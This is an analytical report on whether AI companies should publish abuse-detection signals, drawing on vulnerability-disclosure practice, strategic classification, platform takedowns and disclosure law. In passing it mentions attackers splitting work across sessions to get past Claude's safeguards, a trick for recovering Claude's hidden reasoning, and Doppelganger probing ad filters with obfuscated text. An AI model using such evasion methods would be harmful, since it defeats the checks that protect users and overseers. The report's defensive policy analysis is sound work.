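Many defenders share their rules openly. Sigma is a public format for rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack, and its main collection is open to anyone, including attackers. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied the exceptions in nine years of changes to that collection. Maintainers add exceptions when a rule raises too many false alarms.

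Maintainers added about five exceptions for every one they removed, and about 87% of exceptions were still in place three years later. Maintainers were no more likely to revisit an exception when the rule was the only one in the collection for a particular type of attack. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exceptions go unreviewed because people usually review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exception silences that alarm.

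Nine years of public access did not prevent this build-up, which supports Schneier's point that openness helps only if someone reviews what is published. But public access did let outsiders find and measure the problem. An AI company's private rules could have the same problem, and only its staff could find out. Exceptions are a particularly sensitive part of a rule because they describe what it ignores, so a company might publish a rule's purpose and error rate but keep its exceptions private.

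The study measured changes in the text of the rules and did not count attacks, so it can't show whether publication made the rules less effective. The method also misclassified some changes. In a sample that one of the researchers checked by hand, about 83% of the changes counted as new exceptions were genuine.

### Signals that survive disclosure

Some detection rules keep working after everyone knows them. Researchers study these rules in a field called strategic classification, which models the contest as a game. A decision-maker commits to a rule, and people who know it change their features if the better result is worth the effort or expense. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) traces the formal version to work published in 2016. As with Kerckhoffs's principle, the designer assumes the other side knows the rule and looks for one that will still work.

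Suppose a fraudulent account earns its owner $50 a month. If a company publishes that it flags accounts using a certain email provider, and an address from another provider costs ten cents, the owner will switch and the signal will lose its value. But if the owner can avoid a rule only by sending so few scam messages that the account earns nothing, the owner can't profit from knowing the rule.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes between gaming and improvement. Gaming changes how a system classifies someone but not what the system is meant to detect, as when a fraudster switches email providers and keeps committing fraud. Improvement changes both, as when the fraudster stops sending scam messages. To tell the two apart, a company has to know which features are part of the misconduct and which merely tend to accompany it. Both kinds of feature can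 predict abuse equally well until someone starts to game them, so a classifier's accuracy doesn't show which is which.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proposes a model in which the same change can be manipulation under one classifier and partly a real improvement under another. A company would therefore have to reconsider which features are safe to publish whenever it changed its classifier.

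Cofone and Strandburg use similar reasoning to argue that companies and governments exaggerate the danger of gaming. In their analysis, disclosure does harm only if the measured feature is an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about, people can change it easily enough, and the changes lead to worse decisions. Some strategic changes improve decisions. For instance, a legitimate security tester who learns why a system keeps flagging their work may be able to avoid a wrongful ban.

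Their argument covers many kinds of automated decision, but it is probably too optimistic about fraudulent AI accounts. A loan applicant can't easily rewrite years of repayment records held by a bank. Someone who opens fraudulent accounts controls more of the features, because they can invent the name, buy the card and choose the address. Mistakes also matter less to them, because they can discard the account and try again.

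Distillation involves both kinds of signal. A developer who needs a million answers a day can't greatly reduce that total without collecting less training data, but can spread the requests over 5,000 accounts at 200 a day each, or over 50,000 accounts at 20. The AI company can see the total only if it recognises that the accounts belong together. It may have to link them through shared cards, proxies or sign-up habits, which the developer can change much more easily than the total. The company could therefore say publicly that it looks for large-scale collection across linked accounts, while keeping secret how it links them.

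Companies also have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a decision-maker can respond to gaming either by hiding a weak signal or by investing in one that is harder to fake. Hiding it may be cheaper for the company even when the better signal would benefit everyone else enough to justify its cost. If a company says only that disclosure would help attackers, outsiders can't tell whether it has tried to find a better signal.

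## Do the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities carry over to detection signals?

Software makers have also had reasons to hide a weakness instead of paying to fix it. Security researchers responded by setting a date for publishing a flaw, whether or not the maker had fixed it. AI researchers have since borrowed the idea for other kinds of dangerous knowledge. The idea only partly fits detection signals, mainly because publishing a signal does not fix anything.

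### From private report to publication

People who find a software vulnerability can handle it in three ways. With full disclosure, they publish everything immediately, so users and attackers learn about it at the same time. With non-disclosure, they keep it secret, as spy agencies do with flaws they want to exploit. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. With coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they tell the software's maker privately and publish later, usually by a deadline. Hall and colleagues write that security researchers widely regard both the private warning and the later publication as best practice.

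Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, followed these steps from 2021 until November 2026:

1. The team sent the maker a detailed technical description and a deadline 90 days away.
2. The maker developed a patch, which is a corrected piece of software, and released it to users.
3. If the patch came in time, the team waited 30 days for people to install it, then published the details.
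4. If there was no patch after 90 days, the team published anyway, though it could allow 14 more days if a patch was nearly ready.

Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers let software makers choose the disclosure date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team later gave makers 90 days, or seven if attackers were already exploiting the flaw. By July 2025, it had applied the 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch.

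### Why deadlines became shorter in 2026

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced these steps with a single fixed deadline. It now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if the maker hasn't fixed it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributes the change to AI. Attackers can use AI to find the same flaws sooner, and can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

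Anthropic, which uses Claude to look for flaws in other people's software, shortened its deadlines three days later. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the similar reason that if one model can find a flaw, another increasingly will too.

| Policy | Deadline without a patch | Wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
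| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days | No separate wait |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | No separate wait |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | No separate wait |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |

The two policies differ on whether secrecy still helps after a patch. Silvanovich thinks secrecy at that point gives users a false sense of safety, while Anthropic still wants to give them time to install the patch. For now, Project Zero's fixed date also has the odd effect of delaying some publications. If a maker fixes a flaw on day 10, the team publishes on day 90, whereas under the old rules it would have published on day 40.

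Software makers told Project Zero that abruptly shortening its disclosure deadline could do harm. They might fix a minor flaw that has a deadline before a more serious one that has none, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its own disclosure deadlines. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline unpublished, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

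### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announced each new flaw within about a week of reporting it. It named the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gave no technical details. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, called the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He wanted to help companies that build products from other companies' software. A phone maker, for instance, may be slow to pass on a patch because it doesn't know that its chip supplier has a flaw to fix.

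A typical entry on Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, gives little more than a vendor and product, such as "Apple, Image Codecs", and two dates. The list also shows which flaws are overdue. On 3 November 2026 there were six, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

Anthropic publishes even less at first. It computes a hash from the details of each finding and posts only the hash and a date. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had not changed the details since it posted the hash. Anthropic sometimes also lists an earlier date, which comes from its own records and which the hash cannot confirm.

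### Does disclosure speed up patches or attacks?

Economists have studied what attackers and software makers do when someone publishes a flaw. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) start with a simple model. If an attacker launches k attacks at random, a share n of computers have the flaw, and a share θ of those have the patch, the attacker can expect kn(1 − θ) successes. With 1,000 attacks and 40% of computers affected, the attacker can expect 400 successes before anyone installs the patch and 200 once half the affected computers have it.

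Publishing a flaw alerts more attackers to it but also prompts users to protect themselves. The researchers couldn't tell from the model which effect is larger, so they measured attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They chose 328 flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit them during nine periods of five to seven days each between November 2002 and December 2003.

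On average, flaws with a public patch attracted more attacks than secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. But when the researchers adjusted for time, they found that a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks. A patch for a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, presumably because attackers could use the patch to find the flaw, and attacks then gradually declined.

The study also found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly. This is encouraging for openness, but the number of secret flaws it covered dropped from 38 in the first period to five in the last. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

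*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more targets under full disclosure than under more limited disclosure, though full disclosure apparently did not raise the total number of attacks. The main benefit of limiting disclosure may therefore be that it gives defenders time to prepare.

The evidence on software makers mostly favours publication. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from two vulnerability databases to study how disclosure affects the time makers take to release a patch. An earlier version of this work concluded that early disclosure led makers to patch sooner.

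A blog post, Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), reanalysed their data from 2001 to 2003 and reached the same conclusion, but its calculation doesn't support that conclusion. In the raw data, makers took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws, perhaps because people reported the worst flaws privately and makers fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post reported a 35% longer wait for a patch when flaws were disclosed privately. But the 35% is an increase in the rate at which patches arrive, which means a shorter wait. The result also reverses in 2003, and the model fits the data poorly.

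Arora and colleagues summarise an earlier theoretical model in which neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was best. A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the software maker while giving it time to prepare a patch.

### What happens when there is no patch

Detection signals have no equivalent of θ, the share of computers with the patch. If an AI company publishes the sign-up habit that exposes a network of resellers, more resellers learn to avoid it, but customers have nothing to install. Other AI companies can start looking for the same habit, which helps only until the resellers change it. The company that published the signal loses some of its ability to detect resellers unless it has another signal to replace it.

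Private warnings also work differently, because a software maker can remove the flaw it is warned about, while another AI company that receives a signal can use it to find accounts but can't stop it from decaying. Each extra recipient might also leak the signal. Project Zero refuses to share its reports even with organisations that a flaw affects, partly because it has seen such sharing increase leaks and slow patches.

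Keeping a software flaw secret leaves users exposed to a danger they don't know about, and the danger grows as attackers become more likely to find the flaw. A company that withholds a detection signal, by contrast, may protect users, because it can keep catching the people who would defraud them. The secrecy can still hurt customers of another AI company that lacks the signal, or honest customers whom the signal wrongly flags.

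The argument that AI justifies shorter disclosure deadlines is also weaker for signals, because attackers can't search for them on a private copy the way they can for software flaws. AI agents may make it easier to probe a live service, but the findings about software flaws can't show how much faster agents would uncover a signal.

Deadlines also depend on one organization finding the flaw and another having to fix it. When Project Zero finds a flaw in another company's software, the threat of publication makes that company hurry. With detection signals, the same AI company holds the signal and has to build its replacement. It can set itself a deadline, but nobody outside the company knows enough to enforce it.

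### Shevlane and Dafoe's objection

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing rules from software security without checking that they fit. OpenAI had delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also drew on software security, but to argue for releasing the model, on the grounds that attackers would build one like it anyway and defenders needed to study it.

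Shevlane and Dafoe judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more by asking whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession, and whether each side could use it. They also ask whether a good defence exists and how hard it would be to put in place. Software flaws are good candidates for publication by this test because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and computers can install it automatically.

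Other weaknesses have no such remedy. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no patch can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because owners could fully solve the problem only by replacing their master-key systems.

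Shevlane and Dafoe write about AI research, but they use a detector as an example of defensive knowledge that attackers can exploit. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the developers trained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reason not to make detectors freely available.

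They also argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For detection signals, these might be mid-sized resellers. A group like GTG-20006 can do its own probing, and a careless scammer may never read a threat report. An AI company that considers only its most capable adversaries will therefore underestimate the harm of publishing.

Their framework favours AI companies in one respect, because a defence is easier to put in place when one organisation can do it centrally, as an AI company can with a new detector.

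### The best reply

Hall and colleagues argue that software security has lessons for AI. They define the vulnerability as the underlying flaw, not the particular attack that someone found. If a company hides the flaw, an attacker may still discover it, and other developers can't learn to avoid the same mistake. They also point out that security researchers generally prefer disclosure in stages to publishing everything immediately, so AI companies could follow their example without giving attackers a working detector.

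Applied to detection signals, this argument resembles Cofone and Strandburg's point that secrecy may let a company put off building a better signal. The argument is weaker when no better signal is available.

The argument for applying software disclosure rules is strongest for gaps in detection, which resemble software flaws much more closely than signals do. When attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting work across sessions, Anthropic had something to fix, and other AI companies may have had the same problem. In such cases, it makes sense to follow the usual rules by warning the other companies, giving them time to respond, and then publishing.

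The disclosure rules would also have given Anthropic a standard for when to publish the trick Moonshot used to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic described the trick while it was still introducing defences, which would normally be too early. But Moonshot was already using it, and when attackers are already exploiting a flaw in other people's software, Anthropic's own policy aims for a fix within seven days. A short delay with a stated end date would have been easier to defend than a long silence or publication with no explanation.

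### What AI companies can borrow

Private notice is still useful, but for a different purpose. Before publishing a signal, a company should warn other AI companies that may rely on it, since publication could weaken their detection too. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. That question makes sense here because the same reseller may use several companies' models.

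A company can also set a default date for publishing each signal. Project Zero chose its 90-day deadline for software, and there is no particular reason to use the same period for signals. A hard deadline could force a company to publish a working signal before it has a replacement. A better rule would be to publish a signal once its replacement has passed testing, and to review any signal still secret after, say, six months. At that review, the company would either publish the signal or explain the delay and set another date.

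A company can explain why it is withholding a signal without revealing the signal. Saying "we have no tested replacement" or "another company still depends on it" would give outsiders some information. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says it will communicate changes to deadlines and the reasons for them "as appropriate". This wording leaves Anthropic plenty of discretion, but its September threat report has no comparable rule for detection signals.

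A company can announce that a signal exists before describing it. It could post a hash of the full description, name the kind of misuse involved and give a date for publication or review. An attacker could uncover a short rule by hashing thousands of likely rules and looking for a match. To prevent this, the company should add a long random string to the description before hashing it, then publish the string with the signal. Outsiders could then check that the company had not invented the rule to justify earlier bans, though they would still need other evidence that it had used the rule.

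Publishing exact dates is riskier for detection signals than for software flaws. Project Zero can safely publish the day it reported a flaw because attackers learn little from the date. But a reseller who lost 50 accounts on the day an AI company announced a new signal could guess the two were connected. The company could avoid this by announcing new signals together every three months.

### Publishing a signal after replacing it

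Suppose an AI company finds resellers by looking for groups of accounts that pay with cards from the same issuer and send the same opening prompt. It wants to publish this signal and has developed a replacement that detects when one account continues a job another left unfinished, which happens when a reseller moves customers between accounts.

In March, the company starts running the replacement without banning anyone based on it. It tests both signals on 1,000 resale accounts that it found by other means, such as buying access from resellers. The old signal catches 800 and the replacement catches 850. Both catch 700 of the same accounts, so together they catch 950.

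Resellers who read about the old signal will change their prompts and cards, which might also hide them from the replacement. The overlap doesn't show whether it would, so the company's staff set up 200 test accounts that behaved like resale accounts but used varied prompts and cards from many issuers. The replacement caught 168 of them, or 84%, close to its usual rate. If it had caught only 40, the company would have kept the old signal secret and said it had no tested replacement.

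The company also checks how often each signal wrongly flags honest accounts. Out of a million, the old signal flags 300 and the replacement flags 200, so honest customers won't be worse off.

In May, the company begins banning the accounts that the replacement finds. It bans them in batches because a sudden wave of bans could expose the new signal, just as a patch can expose a secret flaw. It also posts a hash of the old signal's description and warns other AI companies that it will publish the details in August, which gives them three months to check whether they depend on the same signal.

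In August, the company publishes the old signal with its threshold and error rate. Customers it banned because of that signal can make a better appeal, and researchers can look for honest businesses that would match it. The company keeps using the signal, since some resellers won't read the report or bother to change.

If every reseller adapts and the replacement keeps working, the company will catch 850 accounts in every 1,000, which is 100 fewer than if it had kept both signals secret but 50 more than it caught with the old signal alone. It then tests the next 1,000 independently found accounts. If the replacement also catches far fewer of them than before, the company should look for a shared weakness that its staff missed and delay its next publication.

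A software maker can patch a flaw, publish it and be done with it, but this company's replacement signal will eventually need replacing too. If the company can develop only one good signal for detecting resellers a year, it can't safely publish more than about one a year.

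## What have social media platforms and lawmakers decided about revealing detection?

Social media platforms had to decide how much to reveal about detection years before AI companies did. Twitter and Meta published large amounts of material from the propaganda networks they removed, but kept most of their detection methods secret. Lawmakers in the EU and California accept that companies need some secrecy, but they have also set conditions that AI companies' threat reports rarely meet, such as estimating how often automated systems are wrong and justifying omissions.

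### Twitter's archives

In October 2018, Twitter published about 10 million tweets from accounts it suspected foreign states of running. The Moscow Times' *Twitter Publishes Tweet Trove From Russia, Iran Campaigns* (2018) reports that Twitter linked 3,841 of the accounts to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg, and 770 to Iran. Twitter released the tweets in full but hashed some details that identified accounts. According to a company statement reproduced by beSpacific, specialist researchers could request an unhashed version if they agreed to terms for using it.

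The archive revealed little about detection because it contained the accounts' posts, which the operators already knew, but not the evidence Twitter had used to link the accounts.

Outsiders still learned a good deal from it. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence campaigns, examined in *#TrollTracker* how the Internet Research Agency rebuilt its presence after Twitter suspended its accounts. ASPI, an Australian think tank, later analysed seven datasets that Twitter had linked to Russia, containing 5,361 accounts, and found that 52% of the tweets were retweets.

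*A Large-Scale Longitudinal Multimodal Dataset of State-Backed Information Operations on Twitter* combines 28 sets of tweets linked to 14 countries with ordinary tweets from the same period on similar topics. Anyone building a detector needs both kinds, because they can't measure how often it would flag honest users by testing it only on propaganda.

A researcher named Linvill, quoted by Good Morning America, called Twitter's 2018 release of the archive a "great first step" but doubted that it would help people understand what the Russian operators were doing by then, since they changed their behaviour almost completely every year. These changes limit the archive's value to defenders, but they also mean that Twitter probably lost little by publishing it.

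Twitter added to the public archive until December 2021, then planned to share new data with a consortium of vetted researchers. That programme stalled after Elon Musk bought the company, now called X, in October 2022. Its main legacy is the collections that researchers built from the earlier releases.

### Meta's reports and indicator files

Meta has reported on influence operations since 2017, but it first included specific threat indicators in November 2021, for a Chinese network that spread false claims about COVID-19 (Meta, 2021). Its reports were quarterly until August 2025, when it announced a change of format (Meta, 2025), and they now come out about twice a year. *Meta's Threat Research Indicators*, a public collection on GitHub, has ten entries for the second half of 2026, including operations based in Russia, Iran and Israel.

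Meta sorts the indicators by the steps an operation goes through, from acquiring accounts to responding when a platform removes them. The lists are much more detailed for other companies' services than for Meta's own. For a Moldovan network in 2024, Meta published 12 Telegram addresses, three TikTok accounts and a group on the Russian network OK. For Facebook, it gave only totals, such as "7 accounts" and "23 Pages". Telegram and TikTok could act on the addresses, whereas Meta had already removed the Facebook accounts. But without a list of those accounts, outsiders could not check whether they belonged together.

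In the notes to the files, Meta addresses how it found the indicators by saying that it does "not typically disclose our exact methods publicly". It also warns that sharing one of an operation's links isn't enough to connect a person's account to the operation. The warning is sensible because a successful propaganda site will also have readers who aren't part of the operation.

Meta is much more open about some of its AI detectors. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists several that it has released publicly, including Prompt Guard, which looks for known tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Attackers can run a private copy and test it as often as they like, but other developers get a working detector that they might not have built themselves. Meta can accept the risk of attackers' testing more easily because Prompt Guard is only one of several layers of defence.

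The same report breaks down the prompts that Meta's classifier for hacking-related misuse flagged over about a month. Nearly 92% involved code to exploit software flaws, and about 1% involved ways to avoid detection. Meta reads this as a sign that most of these users were still at an early stage of preparing attacks. The classifier may also be better at recognising exploit code than other kinds of request, and Meta acknowledges that what it observes depends on "where and how we look". Attackers can learn from the breakdown which categories the classifier covers, but knowing its threshold would be far more useful to them.

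Publishing indicators also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* reports that X was slow to remove accounts that Meta had publicly named in November 2023.

### How Doppelganger adapted

Meta's best-documented case is Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for websites that imitated real news outlets. Meta first reported on it in 2022 and later attributed it to two Russian companies, Structura National Technology and Social Design Agency. The *Q3 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin and Torrey, 2024) added about 600 indicators to a public list that already held more than 6,000.

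Governments and hosting companies shut down some of the exposed websites, but the operators quickly replaced many of them, sometimes in less than 24 hours. Thirteen of the new domains on Meta's list were registered on 5 September 2024, one day after the date of the US Justice Department's affidavit on the network.

The operators often kept a site's name and changed only the ending of its address. Holy Land Herald, a site aimed at Israel, appears twice on Meta's list, registered in July under one ending and in September under another. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes the same practice in the operation's central group of sites. A blocklist of exact domains therefore goes out of date quickly, but defenders can still use the names on it to find the replacements.

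On Facebook and Instagram, Doppelganger's operators changed their tactics as well as their domains. They stopped posting links to the imitation news sites, and Franklin and Torrey think this was probably because Meta kept blocking the domains. For a month they tried linking to material on Reddit, Pinterest, Tumblr and Medium instead. They also broke up words with dots and dashes so that automated filters would not recognise them, and replaced politicians' names with nicknames that native speakers found odd.

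They also probed Meta's advertising checks. When Meta rejected an ad, the operators submitted more versions of it, each harder to read, until a thick line covered the text completely. Shortly before the 2024 US election, they submitted a series of ads about croissants. Some had a photo of a croissant, and some had only text about one. Others paired a croissant photo with political text, or a political photo with croissant text. Varying the picture and text separately can show which one triggers a filter, but the operators would have learned little because Meta blocked all of these ads.

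These changes made the operation less effective. By early 2025, according to Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Doppelganger was reduced to posting images with a few words and no links, which Meta calls "memes to nowhere". The operators had also stopped targeting the United States, Ukraine and Poland on Meta's apps, though outside reporting suggested they were still targeting those countries on other platforms.

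Differences between platforms help separate the effect of publication from the effect of blocking. Franklin and Torrey found that many of the changes appeared mainly on Meta's apps. Elsewhere, the operators kept posting direct links to the imitation sites and text without the dots and dashes. Meta's list was public, so operators trying to avoid everything on it should have changed their behaviour everywhere, but they changed it mostly where Meta was blocking them.

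This comparison has weaknesses. Meta made it and has an interest in showing that its defences work better than its competitors'. Other platforms may have ignored the list, giving the operators no reason to worry about it there. Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New in Online Influence* suggests that researchers could compare the operation across platforms more systematically with access to the platforms' data.

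Doppelganger was still active in 2026. It suddenly stopped on Meta's apps in late January, then returned in March with the same tactics, this time targeting Hungary shortly before its election. In late May it resumed targeting France and Germany. Meta does not explain the pause. Meanwhile, people linked to Social Design Agency ran a separate campaign that sent readers through chains of redirects and showed them different pages depending on their location. Meta had described both methods in 2023 and 2024.

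The operators therefore kept using some published methods for two years or more. Other attackers might abandon such methods sooner. Franklin and Torrey describe Doppelganger as the work of contractors whose clients pay them to continue regardless of results, so the contractors may have little reason to redesign a method that no longer works well.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Twitter and Meta chose what to publish in these programmes, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, makes some disclosure compulsory. Three of its articles directly concern detection, and all three now apply.

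Article 15 requires companies to report yearly on how they moderate what their users post or send. A company that uses automated systems must describe them in general terms, state their precise purposes and safeguards, and give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate. It doesn't have to disclose thresholds or lists of features. Most small companies are exempt.

OpenAI already reports under these rules, and its *Transparency Report 2025* covers both ChatGPT and ChatGPT Search. For 2024, OpenAI says it includes accounts terminated for "content-related violations" of the law or its policies. A ban for writing malware would presumably count, but a ban for paying with a stolen card might not. The figures may therefore leave out some of the detection signals that AI companies guard most closely, such as shared cards and proxies.

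An error rate is also hard to measure. If a company bans 10,000 accounts, 500 owners appeal and 100 succeed, the company has reversed 1% of its bans and 20% of those that people appealed. Neither figure is the error rate, because many honest customers never appeal. Trained reviewers could get a better estimate by rechecking a random sample of bans. If they found 20 mistakes in 400 bans, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 8%. The company could publish this estimate without revealing a detection signal. It would need to be more careful about publishing how much abuse each detector misses, since attackers could use those figures to find the weakest one.

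Article 17 gives individual users a right to reasons. When a company that stores users' content suspends or closes an account because that content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user a clear and specific explanation. This has to include:

- the facts and circumstances the company relied on
- whether it used automated systems to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that the user supposedly broke, and why
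- how the user can challenge the decision

The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, and detailed enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively. Article 17 makes an exception for deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, such as spam from networks of fake accounts, but it has no general exception for security. A company that wanted to withhold a detection signal would probably argue that further detail was not "reasonably possible", but the article gives little guidance on when that argument would succeed.

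Article 40 lets vetted researchers ask a company for unpublished data if they need it to study certain serious risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or to assess what the company is doing about them. The company can object that access would create significant security vulnerabilities or expose trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request, such as different data, and a national regulator decides. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

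Article 40 is more useful than a simple security exception because it lets a platform propose an alternative. A platform that refused to reveal which features it used to link Doppelganger's accounts might still provide the accounts' posts and the dates on which it removed them, which would be enough to study how the operators adapted. But the article covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An AI company has no duty under it unless the Commission designates its service.

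### Redactions in California and the EU code of practice

California's Senate Bill 53 has a rule for companies that want to withhold part of what it requires them to publish. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the bill requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. The bill, set out in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its transparency reports mainly describe a new model and its risks, and don't have to cover bans.

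Developers can redact these documents only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. They can limit the description if a full one would cause the harm the redaction is meant to prevent.

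Under this rule, readers can at least see that something is missing. If it applied to Anthropic's threat reports, readers could tell whether Anthropic had withheld the agents and techniques in its biology cases for safety or to protect the scientists. The five-year requirement also means that someone with legal authority can check the justification later. But a developer could describe almost every redaction as necessary for "cybersecurity", and readers couldn't test that.

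The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides the information differently, giving regulators more than the public. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, generally without redactions. They also agree to publish summaries when necessary to deal with serious risks, but can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

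| | Who can see the full document? | What must the public version explain? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, which must keep it for five years | The type of information removed and the reason, as far as is safe |
| EU code of practice | The developer and the AI Office | The main results and safeguards, in summary |

The EU approach lets an outside expert examine the withheld details, while California's gives the public a reason for each omission. A company could do both. The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how closely the AI Office will examine what companies withhold.

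SB 53 and the code address catastrophic or "systemic" risks from powerful models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so they don't cover most of what appears in a threat report. A company that catches a dating-app fraud, for example, can disclose as little as it likes about how it did so.

### How American courts test the case for secrecy

Companies and governments often say that revealing a detection method would help people evade it. American courts have tested this argument for decades under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The act doesn't apply to private companies, but the courts' reasoning is useful.

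Exemption 7(E) of the U.S. Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold law-enforcement techniques, procedures and guidelines. To withhold guidelines, an agency must show that disclosure could reasonably be expected to create a risk that people will get around the law. Courts disagree about whether agencies must also show this for techniques. In a 2010 case brought by the Lowenstein human rights project at Yale, the federal appeals court in New York ruled that they do not have to. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has applied the requirement to both guidelines and techniques.

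Agencies don't need much evidence to meet the test for withholding records. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), a law firm wanted documents on how the US tax agency settled disputes over a type of tax shelter. The Washington court let the agency withhold the documents because taxpayers could use the settlement terms to judge whether cheating was worth the risk. The agency needed to show only "the chance of a reasonably expected risk".

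But agencies have to explain why an exemption applies. In 2014, the same court rejected the FBI's use of Exemption 7(E) for records about its investigation of the politician Tom DeLay, because the FBI had done little more than repeat the words of the statute. The court wanted the FBI to explain which procedures were at stake and how the records would reveal them.

Secrecy is also harder to justify when people already know about a technique. In *Rosenfeld v. Department of Justice* (1995), the appeals court in San Francisco would not let the FBI conceal its use of "pretext" phone calls, in which an agent pretends to be someone else. The FBI argued that it was protecting the particular way it had used the technique. The court replied that an agency could use this argument to hide any technique, however obvious.

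An AI company that wrote only "we can't say more because attackers would adapt" would be in the same position as the FBI in 2014. It could do better by naming the type of signal and explaining how an attacker would use the details. Under the reasoning in *Rosenfeld*, it would have little excuse for hiding that it looks at disposable email addresses, since fraudsters already expect that, but a much stronger case for hiding the particular combination of address, card and prompt that leads to a ban.

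A judge can also read the disputed records in private, and an agency must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the rest. AI companies' customers can't rely on either safeguard, and with no one in the judge's position, a company decides for itself whether its explanation is good enough.

### A dispute over police referrals in Canada

In 2026, a dispute over a mass shooting put pressure on OpenAI to reveal more about its thresholds. The attack killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

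OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then decided whether it met the threshold for referral to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". She added that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account. After police released the suspect's name, OpenAI also discovered that the suspect had used a second account.

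O'Leary promised more transparency about referrals and a periodic review of the automated thresholds. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out a general standard for referrals, under which OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI did not publish the scores at which its automated systems flag a conversation.

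OpenAI had good reason to treat the two thresholds differently. A published score could help someone stay just below it. The public can learn from the referral standard when a private conversation may end up with the police, and OpenAI has made that standard harder to exploit. Reviewers can now find a serious risk even if a user doesn't mention all three of a target, a weapon and a time, so a user who leaves one out may still be referred to the police.

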